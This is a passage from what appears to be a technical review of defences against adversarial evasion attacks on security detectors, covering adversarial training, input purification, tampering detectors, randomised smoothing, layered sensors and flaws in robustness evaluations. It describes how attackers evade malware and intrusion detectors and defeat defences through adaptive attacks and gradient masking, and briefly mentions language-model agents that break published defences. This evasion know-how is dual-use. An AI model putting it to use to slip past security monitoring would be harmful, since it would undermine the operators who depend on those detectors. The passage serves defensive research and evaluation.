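McFadden and colleagues ran a much larger test on Android, with seven detectors, two training periods and ten repetitions of each experiment. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new version of their attack program, REPLICANT, against the current detector, then retrained the detector on every evasive example REPLICANT had produced while learning. These examples became scarce as the detectors improved. The first round produced about 16,000, and the last would have produced 82 if the attack training had stayed the same length. Doubling that length every five rounds raised the last round's total to 221.

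For comparison, they hardened the same detectors with the attack of Pierazzi and colleagues. They then tested both sets of detectors against both attacks, giving the attacker full access to the hardened detector.

| | Hardened with REPLICANT | Hardened with the attack of Pierazzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of REPLICANT | 9.9% | 62.4% |
| Success rate of the attack of Pierazzi and colleagues | 16.3% | 35.6% |
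| Clean F1 in the first month (80.4 before hardening) | 74.8 | 77.3 |

Training the detectors on REPLICANT protected them against an older attack they had not been trained on, and did so better than training on the older attack itself. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the variety of REPLICANT's examples. The older attack always picks the most effective change next, so it keeps producing similar examples. REPLICANT tries many different sequences of changes while it learns, and the detector is trained on all of them.

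Hardening restored about 90% of the recall that detectors lost to REPLICANT. Recall on the unaltered test malware was 100%, and REPLICANT hid 99.9% of that malware from undefended detectors and 9.9% from hardened ones. The study does not give F1 under attack. The recall figure is the best-supported recovery for any detector in this section, because the attacker could use the defended model's own scores.

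The detectors behind these averages differed widely. The random forest lost only 1.5 points of clean F1 and let through 1.9% and 3.7% of altered malware. SecSVM lost 17.9 points of clean F1. A detector called HCC kept almost all its clean score but missed 51.2% of the malware altered with the unfamiliar attack.

Most of the recovery disappeared when the attacker could use code that the hardening had left out. McFadden and colleagues repeated the hardening with only half of the pieces of harmless code that REPLICANT can add. When the attacker was limited to the same half, 8.7% of attacks succeeded, but with the full collection, 91.3% did. Real attackers can take code from any app, so the 91.3% may be closer to what an operator would face than the 9.9%.

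Frequent retraining is the obvious response, and detectors need it anyway because apps and malware change. McFadden and colleagues followed the detectors for three years and summarised F1 over that period. The monthly updates trained the detector on the correct labels of the 400 new apps it had classified with the least certainty.

| Detector | F1 over three years | Success rate of a fixed attack |
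|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Hardened once | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardened once, then monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Hardened, then monthly updates with new adversarial examples | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates gradually undid the hardening, but adding new adversarial examples each month prevented this with almost no loss in F1. The attack's low success rates call for caution because the attack program in this test never adapted to the defence. Against detectors hardened once, the program succeeded 0.1% of the time, while the attacker with full access in the earlier test succeeded 9.9% of the time. The 0.6% in the last row could understate the risk by a similar margin.

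## What do defences outside training add?

Unlike adversarial training, which changes the model, other defences change the input before it reaches the model, look for tampering, or check the model's answer against another source. The best of them detected attacked inputs with an F1 of 0.99, but only when the attacks closely resembled those it was trained on. Some kinds of input cleaning made the detector worse. With randomised smoothing, defenders can prove that small changes to an input will not alter a decision, but attackers can often make larger changes. Support for checks that use several sensors, records and people comes from design arguments rather than tests.

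### Cleaning the input

Input cleaning alters every input slightly to try to remove the attacker's change while keeping everything else. The simplest version, called bit-depth reduction, rounds each pixel's brightness to a smaller set of levels. Hummel and colleagues used 16 levels on images of handwritten digits. Their undefended network was 98.63% accurate on clean digits and 1.72% accurate under FGSM with a budget of 0.30. They tested the defence only on a milder attack, PGD with a budget of 0.15, where it raised accuracy from 32.47% to 46.56%, a recovery fraction of 21% for accuracy.

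The gain was so small because the rounding steps were too fine to remove most of the attack. Sixteen levels between 0 and 1 are 0.067 apart, so rounding to the nearest level can erase only changes smaller than 0.033. If the attack raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.15, rounding lowers it only to 0.133. Without any defence, accuracy was 75.14% at a budget of 0.10 and 32.47% at 0.15. Linear interpolation gives about 46.7% at 0.133, almost exactly the defended network's accuracy. The rounding may therefore have done little more than shrink the attack by a ninth. An attacker who knew about it could even benefit, because a change of 0.17 rounds up to 0.20.

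Newer methods clean the input with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to recover clean data from noisy data. The defender adds noise to mask the attacker's change, then the diffusion model removes the noise. According to *NADD* (2026), cleaning happens before classification, so the classifier needs no retraining. Some versions use another classifier to steer the cleaning towards the right class, which gives the attacker a second model to fool.

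*NetDiffuser* (2026) tested this kind of cleaning on network traffic. Under an ordinary FGSM attack, cleaning raised a detector's accuracy from 1.27% to 84.19%. On attack traffic that a diffusion model had generated to look more natural, it lowered accuracy from 94.91% to 82.80%. The two cleaned scores are nearly the same, which suggests that cleaning distorts traffic enough to limit accuracy to about 84%. Most real traffic is unaltered, so an operator would need to know how cleaning affects ordinary connections before using it. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the method as only a potential direction for intrusion detection.

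Diffusion cleaning uses fresh noise each time, so the same altered input can be caught once and get through the next time. *FlowPure* (2025) therefore reports both an average score over repeated submissions and a worst-case score, which counts the attack as successful if any submission gets through. If an altered input gets through 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 65%.

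The randomness also makes testing harder. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on diffusion-based cleaning took two days on two high-end graphics processors, and the cleaner sometimes caused errors by chance. A tester with less computing power might have given up and reported that the defence worked.

### Detecting attacked inputs

A second approach checks the input for tampering without changing it. *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, a University of Málaga study by Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues, compared several ways of doing this for industrial anomaly detectors, which look for faults, theft and intrusions in equipment data. It used two datasets, one on electric vehicle charging sessions and one from sensors in a test room built to imitate a semiconductor clean room.

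The researchers built their attacks on a substitute neural network and transferred them to six detectors, four based on decision trees and two on neural networks. They kept altered readings within valid ranges and left categories such as connector type unchanged. At a budget of 0.31, the recall of CatBoost, one of the tree-based detectors, fell from 0.921 to 0.685 on the charging data and from 0.978 to 0.851 on the clean-room data.

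(The study also lists attack success rates, which look much milder. For CatBoost on the charging data, the rate is about 2% at a budget of 0.11, although a recall of 0.835 means that the detector missed about 16% of anomalies. The listed rates appear to be shares of all readings instead of shares of anomalies.)

One way to spot tampering is to round or smooth the input and compare the model's predictions before and after. The idea is that an attacked input sits in a fragile spot, so a small change moves its prediction a lot. Meskini and colleagues measured the movement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

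$$D = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

where $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the probabilities of class $i$ before and after the transformation, and flagged an input if $D$ exceeded 0.1. If the probability of "normal" drops from 0.9 to 0.8, $D$ is 0.04 and nothing happens. If it drops to 0.6, $D$ is 0.23 and the input gets a flag.

The other methods used a separate detector. An Isolation Forest and a generative network learned only from unattacked data and flagged unusual inputs. A second CatBoost model and a small neural network learned from labelled examples of attacked and unattacked inputs. The F1 scores below measure how well each method distinguished attacked from unattacked inputs.

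| Method | Charging data | Clean-room data |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing predictions after rounding or smoothing | 0.08–0.52 | 0.00–0.79 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.33–0.34 | 0.40–0.42 |
| Generative network | 0.35–0.36 | 0.28 |
| Neural network trained on attacks | 0.85–0.92 | 0.62–0.66 |
| CatBoost trained on attacks | 0.93–0.95 | 0.99 |

Most scores in the first row were below 0.3, and the few good ones came from particular pairings of transformation and detector. For example, rounding to 16 levels scored 0.79 with one clean-room detector and 0.14 with another. Accuracy was again misleading, because some forms of rounding reached about 85% while finding few of the attacks.

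Rounding and smoothing also failed as cleaning methods. On the charging data, CatBoost's F1 under attack was about 0.77 on raw inputs and 0.28 after rounding to 16 levels. Judging by the published rates, 15–16% of charging sessions were anomalies, so a detector that flagged every session would score about 0.27. Most of the charging detectors scored close to 0.27 after rounding or smoothing, which suggests they could no longer distinguish anomalies from normal sessions. Coarse rounding may erase the difference that marks an anomaly, because a charging record has only six entries, whereas an image of a digit has hundreds of pixels that partly repeat one another.

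CatBoost trained on attacks achieved impressive scores, took less than a tenth of a millisecond per input and required no change to the detector it protected. Meskini and colleagues also report that it generalised to attacks it had not seen. However, some of those attacks differed little from ones it had seen. On the clean-room data, PGD and a variant of FGSM lowered CatBoost's recall to identical values, to three decimal places, at every budget. The researchers acknowledge leaving out attacks that do not use gradients. They also did not test an attacker who tries to fool the anomaly detector and the tampering detector together.

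Like the classifier for attacked X-ray images, such a detector can pass flagged items to a person.

### Combining models

An operator can run several models and combine their outputs by vote. Suppose each of three models misses 20% of disguised threats and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless items.

| Rule | Threats missed if errors are independent | Threats missed if errors coincide | False alarms if errors are independent |
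|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm if two of three agree | 10.4% | 20% | 0.03% |
| Alarm if any one does | 0.8% | 20% | 2.97% |

Combining models helps only if they make different mistakes, and transfer attacks work because models often make the same mistakes. In their review *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, Radanliev, Santos and Maple conclude that similarity between architectures strongly affects how well attacks transfer. Combining three networks of the same design, trained on the same data, would therefore add little protection.

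Mixing model designs may not be enough either. A random forest already combines the votes of many trees, and Meskini and colleagues generated their attacks using a neural network, a different kind of model. The forest still lost a quarter of its recall on the charging data at a budget of 0.31.

Meskini and colleagues also review earlier combined models, including one by Babadi and colleagues that joined several tree-based models with a convolutional network. It detected attacks on industrial systems with 98–99% accuracy. The test covered only two types of attack and no transfer attacks, so it gives little idea of how the models would perform against an attacker who targets their shared weaknesses.

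### Features that an attacker cannot cheaply change

A developer can also make the model rely on information outside the attacker's control. In the toy detector from the first section, with the score $3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.5$, an attacker with a budget of 0.15 lowered a threat's score by 0.75, from 0.50 to −0.25. If the attacker can change only $x_2$, the same budget lowers the score by 0.30, to 0.20, and the alarm still sounds. But if the attacker can raise $x_2$ by more than 0.25, the threat gets through. If the developer removes $x_2$ from the model, changing it no longer affects the score, but the model also loses any information $x_2$ gave about threats.

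The fraud test by Zeng and colleagues comes closest to measuring the effect of restricting features. Limiting the attacker to realistic entries protected the online payment detector, which relied mostly on entries that fraudsters cannot edit, but it did not protect the loan detector. Restricting features therefore works only if the remaining features are informative.

A developer who removes every feature an attacker can set or influence may lose most of what distinguishes an attack from ordinary network traffic. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) sorts features into those an attacker sets directly, those an attacker influences through sustained behaviour, and those that depend on the victim or the network. In the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset, attackers directly set 14 of the 25 features, including the destination port, packet counts and protocol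 flags. The delays between an attacker's own packets also belong in the first group, but averages over both directions belong in the second, because the victim's replies affect them.

### Proving that small changes cannot work

All the defences so far could fail against an attack that nobody has tried. Certified robustness instead proves that no change within a stated budget can alter the decision. The usual method for large models is randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise to each, classifies every copy and takes the most common answer. If the true probability of that answer is at least $p$, and $p$ is above one half, the vote cannot change for any alteration with an $\ell_2$ size below

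$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

The formula works because a small alteration only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds largely overlap. After an alteration of size $s$, the probability of the original answer is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{s}{\sigma}\right),$$

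which reaches one half exactly when $s = R$.

In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) give an example with $\sigma = 0.3$ in which 90 of 100 noisy copies of a file are classified as malicious. This share could overstate the true probability by chance, so they use a cautious lower limit of about 0.78. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.78)$ is about 0.77, the certified radius is $0.3 \times 0.77 \approx 0.23$. An alteration of size 0.1 would leave the probability of "malicious" at 0.67 or more. If only 60 copies had been classified as malicious, the lower limit would be below 0.5 and the software would have to abstain.

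An attacker can exceed a radius of 0.23 by making small changes to many features. Changing $d$ features by $\epsilon$ each gives a total change of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ in $\ell_2$ norm. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, changing 14 features gives 0.19, which is inside the radius, while changing 25 gives 0.25, which is outside it.

#### A certificate for network traffic

Li applied smoothing to two language models that classify network connections from a text description of their features. He added noise only to the features that attackers can directly set, so the proof covers only changes to those features. He trained the models either on clean data or on a mixture of clean and noisy copies. Certified accuracy is the share of test connections that the system classifies correctly and certifies to a given radius.

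| Dataset and model | Clean training, radius 0.05 | Noisy training, radius 0.05 | Noisy training, each attacker-set feature moved by up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3-8B | 20.6% | 76% | 69.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3-8B | 14.4% | 68% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3-8B | 33.3% | 82% | 65.0% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 100% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3-8B | – | 4% | 3.0% |
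| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3-8B | – | 10% | 3.6% |

Smoothing is nearly useless on a model trained without noise, because the model's predictions vary too much under noise for any class to get a clear majority. On the third dataset, even the usual training with noise failed. Using four noisy copies per example instead of two raised certified accuracy at the smaller radius to 76% and 69%.

On CIC-IDS-2018, limiting the noise to attacker-set features raised certified accuracy by between 4 and 19 points over noise on every feature, when the comparison model was also trained with noise on every feature. An initial comparison showed a much larger gap, 76% against 4%, because the training noise had covered only the attacker-set features. Noise on a random set of the same number of features scored within two points of noise on the attacker-set features, on average. Choosing the attacker's features therefore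 adds little to certified accuracy, but it is still necessary because a certificate for other features would not cover the attack.

The guarantee also covers fewer attacks than one might assume from the percentages. With 200 votes, even a unanimous result supports a probability of only 0.966, which limits the radius to 0.456 when $\sigma$ is 0.25. An attacker who moves all 14 features by 0.15 makes a change of size 0.56, which is too large for the system to certify at that setting. Adding more noise raises the limit but makes the connections harder to classify.

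Flipping a single protocol flag from 0 to 1 is a change of size 1, which is also too large for the certificate to cover, although Li lists flags among the features an attacker can set. On CIC-IDS-2018, the certificate covers no timing features, and *TANTRA* evaded detection by changing only timing.

Computing time is another obstacle. Each certificate needs 220 answers from a language model with eight billion parameters, and certifying 120 to 168 connections at three noise levels took one to two hours. An operator could certify a few important connections this way, but not a whole network.

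#### When the formula does not fit the noise

Giri and colleagues tested malware classifiers by adding noise to 40% of the feature groups. An ordinary classifier's F1 fell from 99.74% to 89.84%, while their smoothed classifier scored 99.32%. This test measures resistance to random noise of the kind used to train the smoothed classifier. The only real attack they tried was a tool that rewrites a program's code without changing its behaviour, and it hardly affected either classifier. They nonetheless conclude that such rewriting significantly degrades ordinary classifiers, although the ordinary one still caught 99.80% of the rewritten malware.

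A deeper problem with the certificates is that their formula assumes Gaussian noise on every feature that the attacker may change. Giri and colleagues set a fifth of the feature groups to zero and add noise to a tenth of the remaining features, so any one feature is unaltered in about 72% of the copies. Suppose a detector relies on a single feature that lies just above its threshold. At least 72% of the copies would be classified as malicious, and with enough copies the formula would give a sizeable radius. Yet a tiny reduction in that feature would flip all those votes. The smoothed classifier may well be more robust than the original, but the stated radius does not prove it.

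### Time, sensors, records and people

A site can also check the model's answer against other evidence. SINTRA, a project under the European research programme ITEA, is developing systems that do this for ports, airports and other infrastructure. Its partners have built a field lab in the Dutch Port of Moerdijk, according to ITEA's *SINTRA field lab develops next-generation security solutions in the Port of Moerdijk* (2025). SINTRA's *Adversarial attack prevention and mitigation report* (2026) describes four checks but gives no measurements of how they perform under attack.

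**Agreement across frames.** A camera system can require a sign of smoke or fire to persist over several video frames before it raises an alarm, and tracking software can follow a person through frames in which the detector fails. SINTRA argues that an attacker would then have to fool the detector in many frames instead of one. That is sound for tracking, but a persistence rule can also help the attacker. If the system needs 8 detections in 10 frames, avoiding detection in three of them prevents the alarm. Suppose a disguise reduces detection to 30% per frame, independently. A rule of 3 in 10 would still raise the alarm 62% of the time, but a rule of 8 in 10 would raise it only 0.2% of the time. A worn disguise would probably work in most frames, so assuming independence is optimistic.

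**Several kinds of sensor.** The design at the Port of Kemi in Finland combines microphones, vibration sensors and approach sensors with two cameras that watch the same fence from different angles. The software places every detection on one map of the ground. A pattern that fools a camera's classifier has no effect on a vibration sensor, so this is the most convincing of the four arguments. Radar also works in fog, smoke and darkness, when cameras may not.

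**Comparison with records.** The software checks sensor observations against the authorisations in a database and raises an alarm if a truck leaves without one. This could expose a theft that looks normal on camera. SINTRA also presents the check as protection against insiders who forge an authorisation, but the truck's departure would match the forged record, so no alarm would sound. The system would need a second record that the insider could not edit, such as the customer's own order.

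In human review, staff confirm alarms before the site closes a gate or sends guards. This prevents unnecessary responses but, as at checkpoints, it catches missed threats only if staff also check what the software has not flagged.

Another proposal is for the system to automatically raise the confidence threshold for alerts when it detects suspicious data. This would reduce false alarms during an attack meant to flood the control room. But it would make evasion attacks easier, because a disguised threat already has a low score and would now face a higher threshold.

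A companion document, SINTRA's *Robust and resilience of AI systems report* (2026), does contain numbers, but they come from other researchers' papers and mostly describe performance without an attacker. For example, it cites a video system with an AUROC of 88.02% on a collection of surveillance footage. It also describes MMCert, a certified defence for models that combine several kinds of input, but gives no certified score for any port or airport system. The report says that tests of coordinated attacks on several sensors lag behind progress in combining sensors. It also cites a finding that standard industrial detectors that combine sensors degrade sharply when one input is missing. An attacker might therefore do more damage by disabling a sensor than by fooling it.

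### When layers fail together

Designers often justify several layers by multiplying their miss rates. If a camera and a vibration sensor each miss 10% of intruders, both should miss only 1%. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that in 5% of attempts a single cause, such as a power cut, defeats both. For each sensor to miss 10% overall, it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining attempts, and the share of intruders that both miss is

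$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^2 \approx 0.053.$$

The combined miss rate is over five times the expected 1%, and improving either sensor alone can never bring it below 5%.

Layers of defence can fail together for several reasons. Two cameras may view a fence from different angles but run the same classifier, so one pattern fools both. Several sensors may send their data over one network or depend on one administrator's account. A layer can also depend on earlier ones. If the detector misses a person, tracking software cannot follow them, and a guard who reviews only alarms will not see them. Radanliev and colleagues similarly note that errors in perception carry over into decisions and actions in autonomous AI systems, and conclude that no single defence protects every layer.

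An attacker also looks for weaknesses that the layers share, so the layers may fail together more often under attack than in everyday operation. Miss rates measured separately for each layer don't show how often this happens. A tester has to run the same attack against the whole system and count how often all the layers miss it.

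## How can one tell whether a robustness result is sound?

If a detector withstands an attack, either the detector is strong or the attack was weak, and readers can often tell which from the published numbers. For example, if a thorough attack does less damage than a crude one, the test is probably flawed. Dozens of proposed defences failed once someone attacked them properly. In a July 2026 study of security classifiers, one model averaged 98% accuracy under one attack and 36% under another.

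### Why a failed attack proves little

A tester can measure ordinary accuracy on a random sample of inputs. Robustness is harder to measure because it depends on the worst permitted change to each input, and nobody can try every change. Random trials can miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it might find it quickly.

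An attack result is therefore only an upper limit on robustness:

$$\text{true accuracy at budget } \epsilon \;\leq\; \text{accuracy under any attack with budget } \epsilon.$$

Testers can tighten the upper limit on a detector's recall under attack by running several attacks and counting a threat as missed if any of them hides it. Suppose two attacks each hide 40% of threats, with no overlap. Testing with either one alone would suggest a recall of 60%, but testing with both shows that recall is at most 20%.

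The test must also stay within the limits that developers claim for the defence. If they claim protection up to a budget of 0.1, an attack with a budget of 0.3 may show that the defence has little practical use, but it does not disprove the claim.

### Gradient masking

Most strong attacks follow the model's gradient to find adversarial examples. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker but the adversarial examples still exist.

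Suppose the toy detector with the score $3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.5$ rounds each feature to the nearest 0.05 before scoring. The threat at $(0.60, 0.40)$ still scores 0.50. Rounding removes any tiny change to either feature, so the gradient is zero, and FGSM and PGD do not move the threat. A tester would record perfect robustness, even though the earlier adversarial example, $(0.45, 0.55)$, is unchanged by the rounding and still scores −0.25.

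Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence's design can cause this, and an answer to each:

- **Missing or wrong gradients**, as with rounding. The attacker keeps the rounding when computing the score but treats it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. In the toy example, this restores the gradient and the attack succeeds.
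- **Random gradients**, which arise when the defence adds fresh noise to each input. The attacker averages the gradient over many noisy copies.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients**, which arise when the defence passes the input through a long chain of computations. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid the chain.

### Adaptive attacks and the defences they broke

Each of these answers is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. For a detector protected by a separate tampering detector, an adaptive attacker has to fool both. If $g$ is the threat score, $h$ is the tampering score and both raise an alarm at zero, the attacker solves

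$$\min_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \; \max\big\{\, g(x + \delta),\; h(x + \delta) \,\big\}$$

and succeeds if the result is below zero. An attacker who minimises only $g$ is in effect attacking a different, undefended system and hoping that the attack transfers. This is the attack missing from the tests by Meskini and colleagues.

An adaptive test assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may still keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot discover it through queries. New random noise for each input meets these conditions, but a fixed set of numbers added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction.

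Adaptive testing matters because many published defences have failed it. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Carlini and Wagner showed early on that attackers could evade all ten detection methods they examined. Athalye and colleagues then studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The attacks reduced accuracy to 0% for four of the seven. Plain adversarial training, which did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on small colour photographs.

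Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defences faced adaptive tests in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They still broke all thirteen recent defences they examined, using only known techniques. Many developers had reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own. A reader therefore needs to check that an attack described as "adaptive" was designed for the defence being tested.

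Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *AutoAdvExBench* by asking language models to break defences without human help. One agent broke 75% of exercise-style defences but only 13% of real published ones. A stronger model broke fewer of the exercise-style defences (54%) but more of the real ones (21%). These results date from early 2025, and newer models would probably break more.

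The same mistakes recur in related fields. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks also overcame defences for language models. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examined defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data. Researchers had tested these defences with fixed attacks and settings, and simple adaptive changes exposed substantially more data.

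### Checks that a reader can apply

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) adds automatic tests for six ways an attack can fail unnoticed. The table combines the signs that a reader can often find in published results.

| Warning sign | Why it should not happen | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| PGD does less damage than FGSM at the same budget | PGD can reach every point that FGSM can | Steps too short, or a search that got stuck |
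| More steps do less damage | The attack can keep the best input it has found | Software that returns the last input instead |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | A white-box attacker can run black-box attacks too | Masked gradients |
| Random changes succeed where gradient attacks fail | A directed search should do better than chance | Masked gradients |
| A larger budget does no more damage | Every smaller change is still allowed | A search that got stuck |
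| An unlimited budget leaves some threats detected | The attacker could copy a harmless item's features | A faulty attack |
| The score under attack is higher than the clean score | The attacker could leave the input alone | An attack that helps the model |

These comparisons are valid only when the attacks use the same model, test items and budgets. The study by El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested PGD over a narrower range of budgets than FGSM, so PGD's weaker average there is not a warning sign. Raj and colleagues' neural networks pass the first check because PGD did more damage than FGSM at every budget.

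When rules limit the attacker, an attack can fail even with an unlimited budget and the robustness result can still be sound. Suppose a malware attacker can add features but not remove them, and the detector has no negative weights. Adding features then cannot lower the malware score, so the attack fails at any budget and the robustness is real.

Another check is whether the attack was still improving when it stopped. Pintor and colleagues flag an attack if its last ten steps account for at least 1% of its total improvement. They cite two published defences that their developers had tested with only seven and ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps.

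Passing every check does not prove that a defence works. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence that shows none of the five warning signs, yet its apparent robustness comes mainly from gradient masking.

### A PGD attack that could not reach its budget

Two studies by Rajhans and Khawarey illustrate the first check. In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026), they attacked small neural networks that detect phishing websites and network intrusions. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, FGSM cut the phishing detector's accuracy from about 0.91 to 0.30, but PGD cut it only to about 0.72. The researchers interpreted this partly as a sign of stability under PGD.

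Another result in that paper should have raised suspicion. After adversarial training, the intrusion detector had an accuracy of 0.73 on clean data but averaged 0.92 under PGD over budgets from 0 to 0.3. On average, the attack did less damage than leaving the inputs unchanged.

Reviewers asked about the gap between PGD and FGSM. The follow-up study, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026), investigated it by varying PGD's step size while keeping the number of steps at ten. The features were standardised, so a budget of 0.3 means 0.3 standard deviations. The table shows the intrusion detector's accuracy, averaged over the same range of budgets. The second column is the step size times ten.

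| Attack | Farthest it can move a feature | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, step 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, step 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, step 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| FGSM | The full budget | 0.713 |
| PGD, step 0.05 | The full budget | 0.679 |
| PGD, step 0.10 | The full budget | 0.674 |

With the original step of 0.01, PGD could use only a third of the largest budget, so the apparent stability came from the attack stopping early. PGD beat FGSM once its steps were long enough to cover that budget.

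Rajhans and Khawarey also trace the problem to the step size, but they mistakenly state that ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.30 instead of 0.10. They blame clipping at small budgets, but clipping happens only when the attack has already reached the edge of its budget, so the shortfall must occur at large budgets. They also call the effect specific to standardised tabular data, although the same arithmetic applies to any data. The PGD attack by Nasir and colleagues fell short of its budget for the same reason.

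Rajhans and Khawarey recommend a step size equal to the budget divided by the number of steps. This is a bare minimum, because the attack reaches the edge of the budget only if every step moves a feature in the same direction. With a step two or three times longer, the attack can still reach the edge when some steps change direction.

### Near-perfect robustness, or a failed attack?

The July study also tested XGBoost, a popular method that builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Trees have no usable gradient, so the researchers used three black-box attacks. ZOO estimates a gradient by changing each feature slightly and comparing the model's scores. Square Attack makes larger random changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error. HopSkipJump uses only the model's verdicts and searches along the boundary where the verdict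 changes. The table gives XGBoost's average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3.

| Data | Clean | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (smart devices) | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

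The near-perfect scores under ZOO show that the attack failed. Suppose a tree raises the alarm score by 0.4 if a connection lasts longer than two seconds, and an attacker's connection lasts 2.3 seconds. ZOO tries 2.3001 seconds, measures no change in the score and estimates that duration has no effect. Cutting the duration to 1.9 seconds would lower the score by 0.4, but ZOO's trial change is too small to reveal that.

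On the phishing data, running ZOO for ten times as many steps did not change XGBoost's accuracy at all. The extra steps repeated a search that could not work, but a tester might mistake the unchanged accuracy for proof that the attack had done all it could. According to the published settings, ZOO made 980 queries per phishing example at each budget, while Square Attack made 150 and lowered accuracy far more. The gap between the two attacks was similar in all five repetitions of the experiment.

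The choice of attack could also mislead a buyer about which model is more robust. XGBoost was more robust than a random forest on all four datasets under the ZOO attack, but the forest did better on three of them under Square Attack, two of them by small margins.

The choice of attack can even lead a tester to reject a useful defence. Retraining XGBoost on phishing examples altered by Square Attack raised its average accuracy under a new Square Attack from 0.372 to 0.755, but lowered it under ZOO from 0.977 to 0.928.

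The low scores under Square Attack do not measure the danger from real phishing pages. Rajhans and Khawarey say each of the 48 phishing features has two or three possible values, and a shift of 0.3 standard deviations usually gives a value that no page can have. They altered harmless items as well as threats. But they allowed ZOO the same changes, so the comparison between the attacks is still valid.

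### Faulty software and misleading scores

Even a suitable attack can fail because of the software that runs it. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in the four most widely used Python libraries returned the last input it tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. As a result, running an attack for more steps can make it look weaker.

Cinà and colleagues compared attack software by allowing every attack the same number of passes through the model and judging it against a curve that combined the best results of all the attacks. The implementation that scored 26% instead of 90.9% was a version of APGD, a self-tuning form of PGD, in the ART library. The researchers attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Some implementations also crashed or could not use a different budget for each input.

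AutoAttack, a standard package, makes such errors less likely. It combines two versions of APGD, an attack called FAB, and Square Attack (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026). It needs no tuning, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models. But a fixed package cannot adapt to an unusual defence. Pintor and colleagues also warn against using it for transfer attacks, because it returns the original input whenever it fails to fool the substitute model, so the target faces no attack on that input.

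Common robustness metrics are also poor indicators of performance against real attackers, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Umeå University. Meyers tested many combinations of attacks and defences on two collections of small images. No defence helped against every attack, and changing the settings of either the attack or the defence could greatly alter the result.

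One defence in the thesis gave no answer when the model was unsure, and it had the best accuracy because the calculation left out the unanswered images. A security detector could score well in the same way. If it gives no verdict on 500 of 1,000 threats and catches 475 of the other 500, its accuracy on the threats it judges is 95%, but it has caught only 47.5% of all threats.

Small samples are another weakness. Meyers argues that safety standards for life-critical equipment would require at least ten million test samples, but the attacks in the thesis used 100 images each. A hundred trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%, and only for the attack tested.

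Meyers proposes dividing the number of errors by the computing time, to give failures per second. This measure favours slower detectors, because one that runs at half the speed makes half as many errors per second but misses the same share of threats. Meyers acknowledges that defences made small gains on this measure more because they ran longer than because they were more accurate.

### Faults in security data

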